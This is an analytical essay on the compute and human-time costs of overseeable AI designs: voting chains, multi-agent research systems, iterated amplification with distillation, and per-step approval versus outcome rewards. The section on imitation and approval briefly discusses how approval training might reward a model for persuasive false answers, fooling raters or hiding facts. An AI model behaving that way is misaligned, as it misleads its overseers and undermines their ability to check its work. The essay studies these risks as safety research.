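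*LAMaS* (2026), which describes a platform for dividing tasks among models, uses the term critical path for the longest chain of calls, measured by running time. Speeding up a call outside this path does not make the answer arrive sooner. Runs can also use fewer tokens but take longer, as in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026). Runs with several agents sent about 63,000 tokens on average, compared with 121,000 for runs with one agent, but they lasted about 203 seconds, longer than the average for any of the four kinds of single-agent task. The two groups worked on different problems, so the figures don't show which design was better, but they show why anyone measuring an alignment tax has to record time and tokens separately.

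### Votes that keep a long chain from going wrong

One wrong answer in a long chain can also spoil everything after it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) calculated how much compute it takes to prevent this by voting. Their system, MAKER, splits a task into very small steps and asks a model to do each step several times. It accepts an answer once that answer has *k* more votes than any other.

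Let *s* be the number of steps in the task, *m* the number of steps in each call, *p* the chance that the model gets a step right and *c* the price of having it do one step. Setting *m* = 1 gives every step its own call, and *m* = *s* gives the whole task to a single call. To simplify the algebra, Meyerson and colleagues assume that only one wrong answer is a serious alternative to the right one.

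With one step per call, each vote goes to the right answer with probability *p* and to its rival with probability 1 − *p*. Voting continues until one answer leads by *k* votes, which makes this a version of the gambler's ruin problem. The right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). When *p* is 0.99 and *k* is 2, the wrong answer wins on about one step in 9,800. Each vote increases the right answer's lead by an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so a decision takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes.

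With longer calls, many of the votes are wasted. The model gets all *m* steps right with probability *p*^*m*. The strongest rival is an answer with one particular step wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*^(*m*−1). These two probabilities add up to *p*^(*m*−1), and all other draws are scattered among answers that will never win. Each useful vote therefore costs *cm*/*p*^(*m*−1). Multiplying this by the number of votes per decision and by the *s*/*m* calls in the task gives

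total cost ≈ *c* *s* *k* / (*p*^(*m*−1) (2*p* − 1)).

The margin *k* depends on how reliable the whole task has to be. A longer task needs a lower error rate at each step, but raising *k* by one divides that error rate by roughly *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 99 when *p* is 0.99. The required margin therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*.

For a task of 1,000 steps with *p* = 0.99, *m* = 1 and a target of 90%, a margin of two votes is just enough. The task then takes 1,000 × 2/0.98, or about 2,040 step-calls, where a step-call is one attempt at one step. Without voting, all 1,000 calls would be right only about 0.004% of the time. Dividing the step-calls per try by the chance of success, as in the earlier formula, gives about 23 million step-calls per success without voting and about 2,260 with it. A task a thousand times as long would need a margin of four and about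 2,000 times as many step-calls.

The result depends heavily on *p*. If the model got only 60% of steps right, the 1,000-step task would need a margin of 23 and about 115,000 step-calls. At 50% or below, voting can't help, because the rival answer gets at least as many votes as the right one. Longer calls also increase the total. With *k* still at 2, it rises to about 2,230 step-calls when each call covers ten steps, and to about 41,000 when each covers 300.

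Ordinary agents can notice a mistake and go back to fix it, which the formula leaves out. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and corrects 95% of its errors, only one step in 2,000 stays wrong, and a run of 1,000 steps succeeds about 61% of the time without voting. The 0.004% figure is therefore fair for a chain that nobody checks, but not for a good coding agent with tests to run.

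Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier experiments had found that leading reasoning models could usually manage five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, and almost never more. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error, using a margin of three votes and a small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini. By the cost formula, that model was the cheapest of the proprietary models they considered, and more expensive reasoning models would have cost more for the full run even if they never made an error. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, had an even lower projected cost, but its hosting service was less reliable than OpenAI's.

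The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in such answers. This mattered because the formula assumes that errors are independent, and they were not entirely independent. With a more forgiving filter, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than independent errors would produce. One step needed 18 rounds of voting. If a model is usually wrong on a step, asking it again mostly adds votes for the wrong answer.

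MAKER was reliable but not fast. The votes on a single step can run in parallel, so waiting time grows only in proportion to the number of steps. But at five seconds a step, a million steps that depend on one another would still take about two months.

The puzzle is also an unusually favourable case. Every prompt contained the strategy for solving it, so the model only had to apply a rule. A few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle almost at once. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they wanted to study execution separately from insight. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, they had models propose ways to divide the task and vote on them, and they call the results promising.

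Voting on a step also doesn't amount to approving it. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes the voting in MAKER as "stochastic redundancy", which means repeating a random draw until the occasional errors are outnumbered. A vote finds the answer that the model gives most often, and no overseer decides whether that answer is a good idea. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that tiny steps would be easier to audit and confine, which is plausible, but a developer who wanted an overseer to approve every step would need the overseer's work in addition to the votes.

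### Anthropic's research system

Most real work has no known rule for the next step. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product for open-ended research on the web. A lead model plans the search, starts several helpers that each work in a separate context, and combines their results. In an internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading helpers that ran the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found them by dividing the companies among the helpers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

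Anthropic attributes most of this gain to greater token use. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Compared with a chat, its agents typically use about four times as many tokens, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many.

A multi-agent system therefore uses about 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. If the 90.2% gain meant that 1.9 times as many attempts succeeded, each success would take about twice as many tokens. This estimate is rough because the gain comes from one test, while the token figures come from Anthropic's wider data. The difference in cost would be smaller because the helpers run on a cheaper model. Anthropic doesn't report how a single Opus 4 agent performs with 3.75 times its usual token budget, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from dividing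 the work.

The time saving is easier to attribute. Early versions ran one search at a time, which Anthropic calls painfully slow. The lead model now starts three to five helpers at once, and each uses at least three tools in parallel. These changes cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. The lead model still had to wait for every helper in a batch to finish, so one slow search could hold up the whole system.

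Poor coordination also wasted work. Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes started 50 helpers for a simple query. When the lead model gave only a brief instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one helper studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic then had the lead model write each helper a detailed brief, which also used tokens. It advised against such systems for jobs whose parts depend closely on one another, and thought in mid-2025 that most coding offered less parallel work than research. No overseer approved the helpers' steps, so all of this overhead came from dividing the work rather than from approval.

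### One agent and several on the same budget

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tried to hold compute fixed by giving one agent and five multi-agent designs the same allowance of thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while working towards an answer. The test questions required linking several facts. In one multi-agent design, a planner divided the question among workers that answered in sequence. In another, two models answered separately and criticised each other's answers before another model chose the final one. The table gives the average share of correct answers over four models and two sets of questions.

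| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Best of the five multi-agent designs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, no design had room for useful reasoning. The single agent led at larger budgets, although its lead almost disappeared at the largest. It also often used far fewer tokens than the limit allowed. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, one of Google's Gemini models typically wrote about half as many thinking tokens alone as it did when the work passed through a sequence of workers. The comparison also excluded prompt tokens, and a system that makes more calls has more prompts to process. Both facts suggest that the difference in compute was larger than the table indicates.

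Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let *C* be everything the single agent can read, *Y* the right answer and *M* the messages that workers pass to each other. If the workers produce *M* from *C* alone, *M* cannot contain more information about *Y* than *C* does. An ideal reader of *C* would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of *M*.

The theorem is about ideal readers, but real models can lose track of what they have read. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the single agent still did better, but when they replaced 70%, the sequence of workers did clearly better. The argument also requires that the single agent has access to everything the workers read. If ten helpers each read different files, and those files don't all fit in one agent's context, the helpers' messages may well contain facts that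 the single agent never saw. Anthropic's board-member question looks like that kind of case, but Tran and Kiela's questions do not.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team on tasks that required tools, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3%, but results ranged from a gain of 80.8% on financial analysis to a loss of 70.0% on planning tasks in Minecraft.

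The run records suggest why. On a financial question, one agent could study company filings while another read regulatory news and a third looked at the company's operations. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, put the stone in place and make the wall. A coordinated team had one agent research the recipe and a second check the supplies, which every agent could already see, before a third did the only necessary work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults and so the closest match to the billing repair, all four kinds of team did worse than one agent, by 2% to 15%. Each combination of model and team tried only 20 of these faults, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

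Kim and colleagues say that they matched the budgets, with a mean of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but some of their other figures are hard to reconcile with this. Teams with a central coordinator succeeded about as often as single agents (46.3% versus 46.6%) but had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which would normally mean that they used about three times as many tokens. The experiment did match the maximum number of rounds, but token use can still differ under that limit. If the teams used more tokens, their losses count more heavily against them, and some of their gains may be due to the extra tokens.

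The most reliable finding was that a team helps less when one agent is already good at the task. In these experiments, teams tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and agents have since become much better, so a single agent probably now exceeds that rate on more tasks. For a developer who divides work to make it easier to oversee, the division would then improve performance less often and more often only add cost.

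Efficiency figures also need careful reading. *CuriousTogether* (2026) measures efficiency as score per token, and finds that a single agent is most efficient at answering factual questions while groups are most efficient at writing stories. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight, but the total number of tokens, which is what the customer pays for, kept rising as teams grew.

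### Inputs too long for one agent

The case for dividing work among many calls is much stronger when the material is too long for a model to use well. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored long inputs outside the model, in a programming environment. The model starts with little more than the length of the input and a short extract. It then writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a model on as many pieces as it needs. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which each call works in its own context and returns only its answer to the call above. This keeps down the amount of text to be read, but a clue that no call includes in its answer is lost.

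One test in Zhang and colleagues' experiment required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a document, much like checking a contract for clauses that contradict each other. GPT-5 reading the whole document scored 0.1 out of 100 at an average cost of 16 cents. The recursive system, which used GPT-5 at the top and the cheaper GPT-5-mini below it, scored 58.0 for 33 cents with one level of calls and 76.0 for 39 cents with three. On questions about large programs, some of which were too long for GPT-5 to take in, one level of calls raised the score from 24.0 to 62.0 and lowered the average cost from 13 cents to 11. On a third test, which required labelling nearly every entry and adding up the results, the system scored 56.0 compared with 44.0 for GPT-5 alone, but cost three times as much.

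These averages include a few very expensive runs. The median recursive run cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but some runs kept making calls without finding an answer. In one setting the average cost was $1.10 with a standard deviation of $3.25, so a customer could not count on paying close to the average. All the calls ran one after another, so the experiment did not measure how much time a parallel version would save.

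Adding levels of calls sometimes lowered the score. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 66.0 on the questions about programs when it could search the text with code but could not call other models. With three levels of calls, its score fell to 44.0 and its average cost rose from 18 cents to $1.65. It often made syntax errors in its code, and each added level gave it more chances to make them.

How the model divided a problem into subquestions mattered at least as much. On a set of hard reasoning problems, recursive calls raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7 with a single call to 50.6, but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0 to 5.6. With the same model and tools, hints from Zhang and colleagues on how to divide the problems raised the overall score to 65.6 and the mathematics score to 32.0.

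### Coordinators trained on results

Developers have started to train models to divide work. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 recordings of a larger one coordinating work. The small model's scores rose by a median of 28%, and it ran more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, and the model's skill carried over to documents much longer than those it had trained on.

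Other systems also reward the coordinator for economy. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains the coordinator but not its workers, with a reward based on how well the task turns out, how much the work costs, and whether the coordinator's plans are well formed and feasible. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a coordinator to reduce waiting time while keeping accuracy above a set minimum. It assigns credit for time saved along the critical path, the sequence of steps that determines the total wait.

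The largest example comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the company used reinforcement learning to train the coordinator of its Kimi K2.5 model to run up to 100 helpers over as many as 1,500 steps. The company rewarded the coordinator for working in parallel and for finishing, and changed these bonuses during training. It also used a measure based on the critical path, because a coordinator could otherwise appear to work in parallel by starting helpers that contribute nothing. Moonshot has not published the full method, so other researchers can't easily check how much of the performance came from this training. *SwarmBench* (2026) uses the term "agent swarm" for systems like this, in which a coordinator creates helpers as needed instead of relying on a fixed team.

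The alignment tax is measured against the best less safe alternative, which may no longer be a single agent. An approval-bounded tree that takes 90 seconds is much faster than an agent that takes 33 minutes. But a swarm trained on outcomes can have the same shape as the tree, with a longest chain of nine calls. The tree is then no faster than the swarm, and it may be worse at deciding which questions to ask. Suppose reinforcement learning teaches the swarm's coordinator to leave out 300 of the 937 calls because they rarely change the answer. The tree would then make 47% more calls than the swarm for the same result. An overseer could rule out the same 300 calls, but only after noticing the pattern in earlier runs and becoming confident enough to rely on it.

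Some of what these coordinators learn does not depend on outcomes, though. An overseer who reads a plan before it runs can count its calls, find its longest chain and check whether the steps fit together. *E³-Orch* rewards a sound plan, a low cost and a good result. The overseer could judge the plan's soundness directly and estimate its cost fairly well, but would have to replace the reward for the result with a forecast.

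## Whether distillation makes the amplified system cheap

Distillation lets a customer pay for one call instead of a large tree of calls, as long as the trained model copies the tree's answers well. Iterated amplification saves more, because the developer never has to run a large tree.

### A tree built one level at a time

The procedure starts with a model M₀, which may be weak. A human coordinator answers a batch of training questions, asking M₀ several subquestions for each one. The developer then trains a new model, M₁, to produce the coordinator's final answers from the questions alone. In the next round the coordinator asks M₁ the subquestions, and training on the coordinator's new answers gives M₂. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the approach, writes this as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where H is the coordinator and A[n] is the model after n rounds.

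In the billing program, M₀ might be able to determine whether a single function checks for an existing invoice. The coordinator can apply M₀ to every function in a file to work out whether the file could create a duplicate invoice, and M₁ learns to answer that question directly. The coordinator then judges a larger component by applying M₁ to its files, and M₂ learns to judge components.

If every answer takes *k* calls, one call to M₁ replaces *k* calls to M₀, one call to M₂ replaces *k*², and one call to M₆ replaces *k*⁶. If the models are the same size, a call to M₅ takes no more compute than a call to M₀. The coordinator makes *k* calls per question in every round, so training compute grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas each extra level of an undistilled tree multiplies the compute by *k*.

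Suppose each amplified answer takes ten calls and the developer uses 100,000 training questions a round. Six rounds then take a one-time total of 6 million calls. An undistilled tree with six levels needs about a million calls for every question, so distillation saves calls overall after about six questions. In general, *R* rounds of *N* questions, with *k* calls per amplified answer, take *RNk* calls, and distillation starts to save calls after roughly *RN*/*k*^(*R*−1) questions.

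| Rounds, or levels in the tree | Calls for training | Calls per question without distillation | Questions before distillation pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 million | 100 | about 20,000 |
| 4 | 4 million | 10,000 | about 400 |
| 6 | 6 million | 1 million | about 6 |
| 8 | 8 million | 100 million | fewer than 1 |

A company with a single unusual job that needs only two levels should run the tree without distilling it. The last round of distillation is also optional. A developer who has trained M₅ can skip the million calls needed to train M₆ and let a coordinator call M₅ live, which takes ten calls a question. Training M₆ saves nine calls a question, so it reduces the total number of calls only after about 111,000 questions.

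People's time could easily cost more than the calls. If a human spent five minutes coordinating each of the 600,000 training answers, the work would take 50,000 hours. Christiano and colleagues avoid most of this by training a second model to predict how the human would divide a question and combine the replies. If people coordinated 20,000 answers and that model did the rest, the human work would take less than 1,700 hours. Hubinger suggests that M could sometimes take the human's place, for instance when it is confident.

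The break-even figures depend on three assumptions, none of which is exactly true: that each model copies the amplified answers perfectly, that training costs nothing beyond producing those answers, and that customers' questions resemble the training questions.

### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tried the procedure on five toy problems. In one, a table sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model has to find where a given item ends up after up to 63 jumps. For 32 jumps, the coordinator asks where the first 16 lead, then where another 16 lead from there. Without distillation, it would have to keep dividing the question until it reached 32 single look-ups, but the trained network learned to answer directly.

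The networks learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than networks trained on the correct answers. Training on correct answers required tens of millions of them, whereas amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the procedure that divided the questions. This is encouraging for tasks where nobody can supply correct answers, since dividing a question with help is easier than answering it alone. But a short program did the dividing, so the experiments don't show that people could do it for real work. In *Amplifying AI training*, Christiano and Amodei called their exploration of the method preliminary and expected later versions to include human feedback.

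Training on the amplified answers took about as much compute as producing them. Each answer took between three and ten calls to produce, and the network trained on it about ten times before the developers discarded the answer. If the same ratio held in the invented example, producing the answers and training on them would together take the equivalent of 12 million calls, and distillation would start saving compute after about 12 questions instead of six. The experiments took no longer than ordinary training because a separate machine produced the answers in parallel.

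The choice of training questions could cause more trouble, because they have to cover the subquestions as well as the questions customers ask. If all 100,000 questions in the billing example were "Why was this customer charged twice?", the model would get no practice at judging a file, and the coordinator would build its answers on bad replies. In the toy problems, Christiano and colleagues could choose a mixture in which every subquestion was reasonably likely to appear. For a real product, a developer would have to guess which subquestions will matter, and each new type requires more training examples. A question about a payment service that opened after training is harder still, because a distilled model might answer as it learned to in training, when a live tree could investigate.

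### Losses that build up

If each round of distillation keeps 95% of the amplified system's performance, six rounds keep 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of what perfect copying would have given. At 99% a round, six rounds keep about 94%. Even if reaching 99% took ten times as many training questions, after about 60 questions the distilled system would have saved as many calls as the 60 million used to train it.

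Distillation losses do more harm when each round of amplification gains little. Christiano and colleagues point out that collaboration between copies doesn't have to be efficient, since ten copies that do 10% better than one still give a useful training signal. If distillation lost nothing, six rounds of 10% gains would improve performance by 77%. If each distillation kept 95% of the amplified system's performance, the improvement would be only 30%. If each kept 90%, the model would get about 1% worse every round, however much the developer spent.

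In the jumping problem, an answer about 32 jumps needs two correct answers about 16. If the model gets 98% of the shorter questions right, the coordinator gets about 96% of the longer ones right, and the next model learns from those answers. The experiments showed this pattern at every level, but the losses were temporary. The developers kept producing new answers and training on them, so as the network improved on short questions, its training answers for long ones improved too. The coordinator could also catch some errors. In a shortest-route task, it checked that the proposed first stop was directly connected to the start and returned a question mark if it was not.

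More rounds may also stop helping even if the copying is perfect. Suppose amplification means a model revises its own answer, and each revision corrects a wrong answer 30% of the time and spoils a right one 10% of the time. A model that starts with 40% right answers gets 54% after one revision, 62% after two and 73% after six. It can never get past 75%, where corrections and new mistakes balance. Yudkowsky's Go-playing network, which stops improving however long it runs, would have a similar ceiling.

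A theorem in *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) covers the case where each round of distillation trains the model's first attempt to match a revised attempt. After *n* perfect rounds, the first attempt is equivalent to the original model's attempt after *n* revisions. Six rounds therefore save six calls per question, compared with nearly a million in the tree. If each training answer takes one call to draft and one to revise, training for six rounds on 100,000 questions each takes 1.2 million calls, so distillation reduces the total number of calls only after the model has answered 200,000 questions. The saving is smaller than in the tree because the revising step stays as good as it was at the start, while in the tree every helper improves each round and the coordinator consults ten of them.

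### When the overseer outgrows the model

A network of fixed size can do only a limited amount of computation in one call. The amplified overseer has no such limit, because the coordinator can always ask more questions. After enough rounds, the overseer may give answers that no network of that size could reproduce in one call.

Christiano calls a model reachable if a chain of models leads to it from the starting point, where the developer can run every model in the chain efficiently and none is better than the amplified version of the one before. Even with a brilliant overseer, the developer therefore needs an efficient model that captures some of the improvement, or the chain ends there. Hubinger thinks the method can compete in training only if the model compresses what the overseer does into something much smaller.

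Distillation can shorten a model's reasoning, but the model still has to read the material it reasons about. In the toy problems, the coordinator never saw the whole table, but the network read all the facts first. The developers reused that work for many questions, which made training about ten times as fast. At ten tokens a line, the billing program's two million lines take 20 million tokens, which is probably too much for one call. A distilled model would have to search the program, run tests and read the results, as an ordinary agent does. If this took 50 calls, it would cost far less than a tree of a million calls, but still a quarter as much as the agent that needed 200.

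Imitation works badly when the model can't match the overseer's abilities. Suppose the overseer identifies a faulty routine after working through thousands of subquestions, and the model can't identify it. A model trained to match the overseer's answers as closely as possible may learn to name a plausible routine just as confidently. It would be more useful for the model to admit that it doesn't know and list three routines to check, but the overseer never gave an answer like that. The developer could have the overseer adjust its answers to the model's ability, making them harder until the model stops learning and then trying easier ones. This takes extra rounds, and the overseer has to find out what the model can manage.

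An overseer who marks the model's answers can avoid this problem by giving the cautious answer a higher mark than the confident guess. This seems to have been one reason Christiano and Ought moved from imitation towards approval.

### Imitation and approval

In imitative amplification, the developer trains M to reduce the difference between its answers and those of Amp(M), which is a human working with M's help. In approval-based amplification, M proposes an answer, Amp(M) rates it, and training makes M more likely to give highly rated answers. The approval version is still myopic, because training rewards each answer only for its own rating, not for anything that happens later.

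Approval may need more calls per question than imitation, because every new answer needs its own rating, while one amplified answer can serve for several imitation updates. If the model tries eight answers to each question and a rating takes ten calls, six rounds take 48 million calls instead of 6 million, and the distilled model must answer about 48 questions before distillation saves calls overall. But training by approval might need fewer questions. Hubinger notes that people generally find it easier to judge an answer than to produce one, so ratings may carry more information than a simple measure of distance from the human's answer. He adds that a powerful language model could measure that distance well enough to remove this advantage.

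The two versions also have different limits. With perfect imitation, each model gives the answer that a human consulting the previous model would give. Repeatedly substituting this description for each model leaves only humans consulting humans, which is HCH. With perfect approval training, each model gives the answer that a human consulting the previous model would rate highest. The same substitution then produces a tree with models that maximize the rating between the humans. For this reason, Hubinger says, the limit of approval-based amplification is not in general HCH.

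Suppose that a human with assistants would correctly blame the billing fault on the routine that resends failed payments, and would rate that answer 8 out of 10. The human would give a 9 to a false but elegant explanation that blames the bank, though nobody in the tree would have thought of it. A perfect imitator would blame the routine, but a perfect approval-maximiser would blame the bank because that answer gets the higher rating. In the next round, the human uses the approval-maximiser as an assistant while rating new answers, so the advice behind those ratings may also be persuasive and wrong.

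Arguing that such a tree is safe is much harder than arguing that HCH is, because the argument has to cover many models, each searching for answers that the humans and models beneath it will rate highly. Hubinger worries that training would directly reward a model for fooling people, and might also lead it to hide facts or make its internal workings harder to inspect. These problems would add to the cost as well as the risk, because a developer who requires a safety check before each new round would find that check harder to pass.

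Approval could nevertheless produce a more capable system. If people can recognise good ideas that they would never have had themselves, the model can go beyond anything HCH would propose. But people may also approve ideas that sound good and turn out to be useless. Hubinger observes that if such ideas take a long time to fail, approval training will at first look more competitive than it is. In that case, the alignment tax could not be measured fairly until the results of the ideas were known.

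The developer can recover HCH by changing what the rating measures. The human decides on an answer before seeing the model's, then rates how close the two are. This method gives up the chance of finding better ideas, since the highest rating goes to the answer the human would have given. It also relies on people not changing their minds when they read a persuasive alternative.

HCH would also favour persuasive answers if a human in the tree asked the assistants to search for the most convincing one. Instructions could forbid this, but some tasks may be too hard without a search. A practical compromise is to imitate the overseer wherever the overseer can divide a task without searching, and to use approval only for the rest. The developer could also limit the answers a model may give, for example to direct quotations from a document, though this would make the model less capable.

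### What recent distillation experiments add

Outside safety research, developers have commercial reasons to make slow systems fast, and their experiments in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how much performance the faster systems keep. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used a cheap model that looked up an expensive model's demonstrations as it worked. They ran the cheap model several times and called the expensive one only when the cheap model's answers disagreed. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, this matched the expensive model's accuracy and cut the cost of an attempt from 5.9 cents to 2.4. On AppWorld, where agents carry out everyday jobs in simulated apps, it kept 79% of the accuracy at 3.5 times lower cost.

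On AppWorld, each success therefore cost about 36% as much as with the expensive model. That is a good trade for one round, but if each of six rounds kept 79% of the performance, only about 24% would remain. The experiment is only loosely comparable to amplification because it did not change the cheap model's weights. The method also works whether the expensive model learned from outcomes or from approval, so the result is little evidence about copying approval-trained systems in particular. The fallback would still suit amplification, since a developer could send most questions to the distilled model and run the tree only when repeated answers disagree.

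*Procedural Memory Distillation* (2026) supports improving the teacher and the student together. It collects lessons from a model's own attempts in a memory, trains the model to work without that memory, and uses the improved model to refresh it. On a science test, this did 3.8% to 5.5% better than two other training methods, one of which was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. On a coding test, it did 7.9% to 13.6% better. Freezing either the model or the memory lowered results on the science test by more than 10%. Because a computer can check the answers in both fields, this is good evidence for repeated distillation but weak evidence for doing it without an outside score. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), which aims to match repeated rounds of self-criticism in a single step, also relies on outcomes, because its model learns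 from a store of past successes.

*Recurrent Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a method that is closer to imitation. It uses a model that can pass its internal state through the same layers more than once. The method trains a version that stops early to match the predictions of the version that makes every pass. The two share their weights, so improving the faster version also changes the slower one. The distillation step uses no outcome score, but it also involves no human who divides questions or judges answers.

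Deep Cogito, a start-up, calls its training method iterated distillation and amplification. According to VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models*, the company runs long chains of reasoning during training and then trains the model on its intermediate thoughts. AI News' *Deep Cogito v2 open source AI hones its reasoning skills* reports that the resulting chains are 60% shorter than those of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and that the company spent less than $3.5 million on all its models. These are the company's own claims. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* compares the company's compute with what others use for post-training, the stage after a model has learned language, so the $3.5 million may leave out most of the cost of the underlying models.

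Deep Cogito describes the method as a promising alignment technique, but the safety case for amplification depends on a human standard for dividing questions and combining answers. A model trained on its own successful searches could learn whatever the search rewards. In mathematics and programming, that is usually a correct final result, so the teacher would in effect be trained on outcomes.

Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closer to compressing a tree in *AgentArk*. They train one model to reproduce the reasoning of several models that debate a question, which moves the computation from use to training. The distilled model takes no more computation to run than a single agent, and they report that it keeps much of the group's ability to reason and correct itself. The debaters can be ordinary models trained on outcomes, and no overseer has to approve what they say.

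A developer can therefore distil both outcome-trained swarms and approval-bounded trees. If both become single models of the same size that need the same number of calls, they cost the same to run, and the alignment tax is the difference in training cost and answer quality. The 6 million calls in the example would also be enough for 30,000 training attempts by an agent that makes 200 calls per attempt. Distillation would remove the tax only if six rounds of amplification taught a model at least as much as those 30,000 attempts.

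## The cost of judging every step instead of scoring the result

When an agent takes 200 actions to repair the billing program, outcome training needs only one score, which comes from the program's tests. Approving each step may require 200 judgements, each taking a person's attention or a model's computing time. Those judgements also provide more information than a single score, so they may be worth the extra attention or computing time.

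### One score for a whole run

Outcome rewards are easy to compute when a program can check the answer, but as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, they don't show which step caused a success or failure. GRPO, a common training method, works around this by comparing several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass the tests, the passing ones score +1.73 and the failing ones −0.58.

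Outcome rewards give every action in an attempt the same value, a weakness that *Attention as a Compass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aims to fix. A pointless search in a passing attempt becomes more likely, and so does the insight that solved the problem. A correct diagnosis in a failing attempt becomes less likely, and *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this lost credit as a main fault of outcome rewards. The errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, but the developer has to pay for those attempts.

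If all eight attempts fail, each score equals the group's average and the agent learns nothing from them. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 92% of groups. An overseer judging each step could still tell the agent that it had searched the right logs and then misread them.

### Three kinds of work

Scoring the outcome has the advantage when code has good tests. Suppose an attempt takes 200 actions and costs $2 to run, testing the patch costs 5 cents, and an AI overseer costs one cent per action. Each attempt then costs $2.05 with outcome training and $4 with approval. Approval is cheaper only if the agent learns as much from about half as many attempts. The comparison assumes the tests measure what the company wants. The double charge appears only every few weeks, so a patch could pass every test and still leave the fault in place.

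Approval has an advantage over training on outcomes when research takes a year to produce a result. A developer could run a thousand projects at once, but each round of training would still take a year, so 20 rounds would take 20 years, which is hardly practical. If overseers can judge the designs in a day, 20 rounds take less than a month, though the overseers may judge badly.

The finished result may also hide flaws in the work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent doing social science, which should not calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then choose the most surprising one to analyse. An overseer who followed the steps would see the hundreds of discarded statistics, but someone who read only the paper would not.

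For some advice, nobody ever learns whether it was right. A company that asks whether to merge with a rival never finds out how the other choice would have gone. The developer could reward the adviser when the client is satisfied, but the client's satisfaction is only an opinion, and the adviser has had a chance to influence it. In such cases, the alternative to approving each step is another fallible judgement rather than a cheap and accurate test.

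### The price of an overseer

If a person spends one minute approving each of the agent's 200 actions during use, every repair takes 3 hours and 20 minutes longer. At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, that time costs $200, a hundred times the agent's own cost of $2. Overseeing a million repairs would cost $200 million.

The 30,000 training attempts discussed earlier contain 6 million actions. Judging them all during training would take 100,000 hours, about a year's work for 50 people, and cost $6 million. That comes to $6 per repair if spread over a million repairs.

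The cost of an AI overseer depends mainly on how much it reads. An overseer the same size as the agent that follows the whole run reads about as much as the agent does, which roughly doubles the total cost. Giving it a short brief for each action would be cheaper, but someone has to write the brief, and if the agent does, it may leave out a fact the overseer needs. An overseer that consults assistants costs more. If each judgement takes ten calls, a repair of 200 actions needs 2,000 overseer calls.

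### Judging fewer steps

A developer can cut the cost of training by having people judge only a random sample of actions. If people judge one action in 20, and the developer multiplies each of those rewards by 20, every action still gets the right reward on average. The cost of human judging falls from $6 million to $300,000. But the rewards become noisier, so the agent will need more attempts, which uses up some of the saving.

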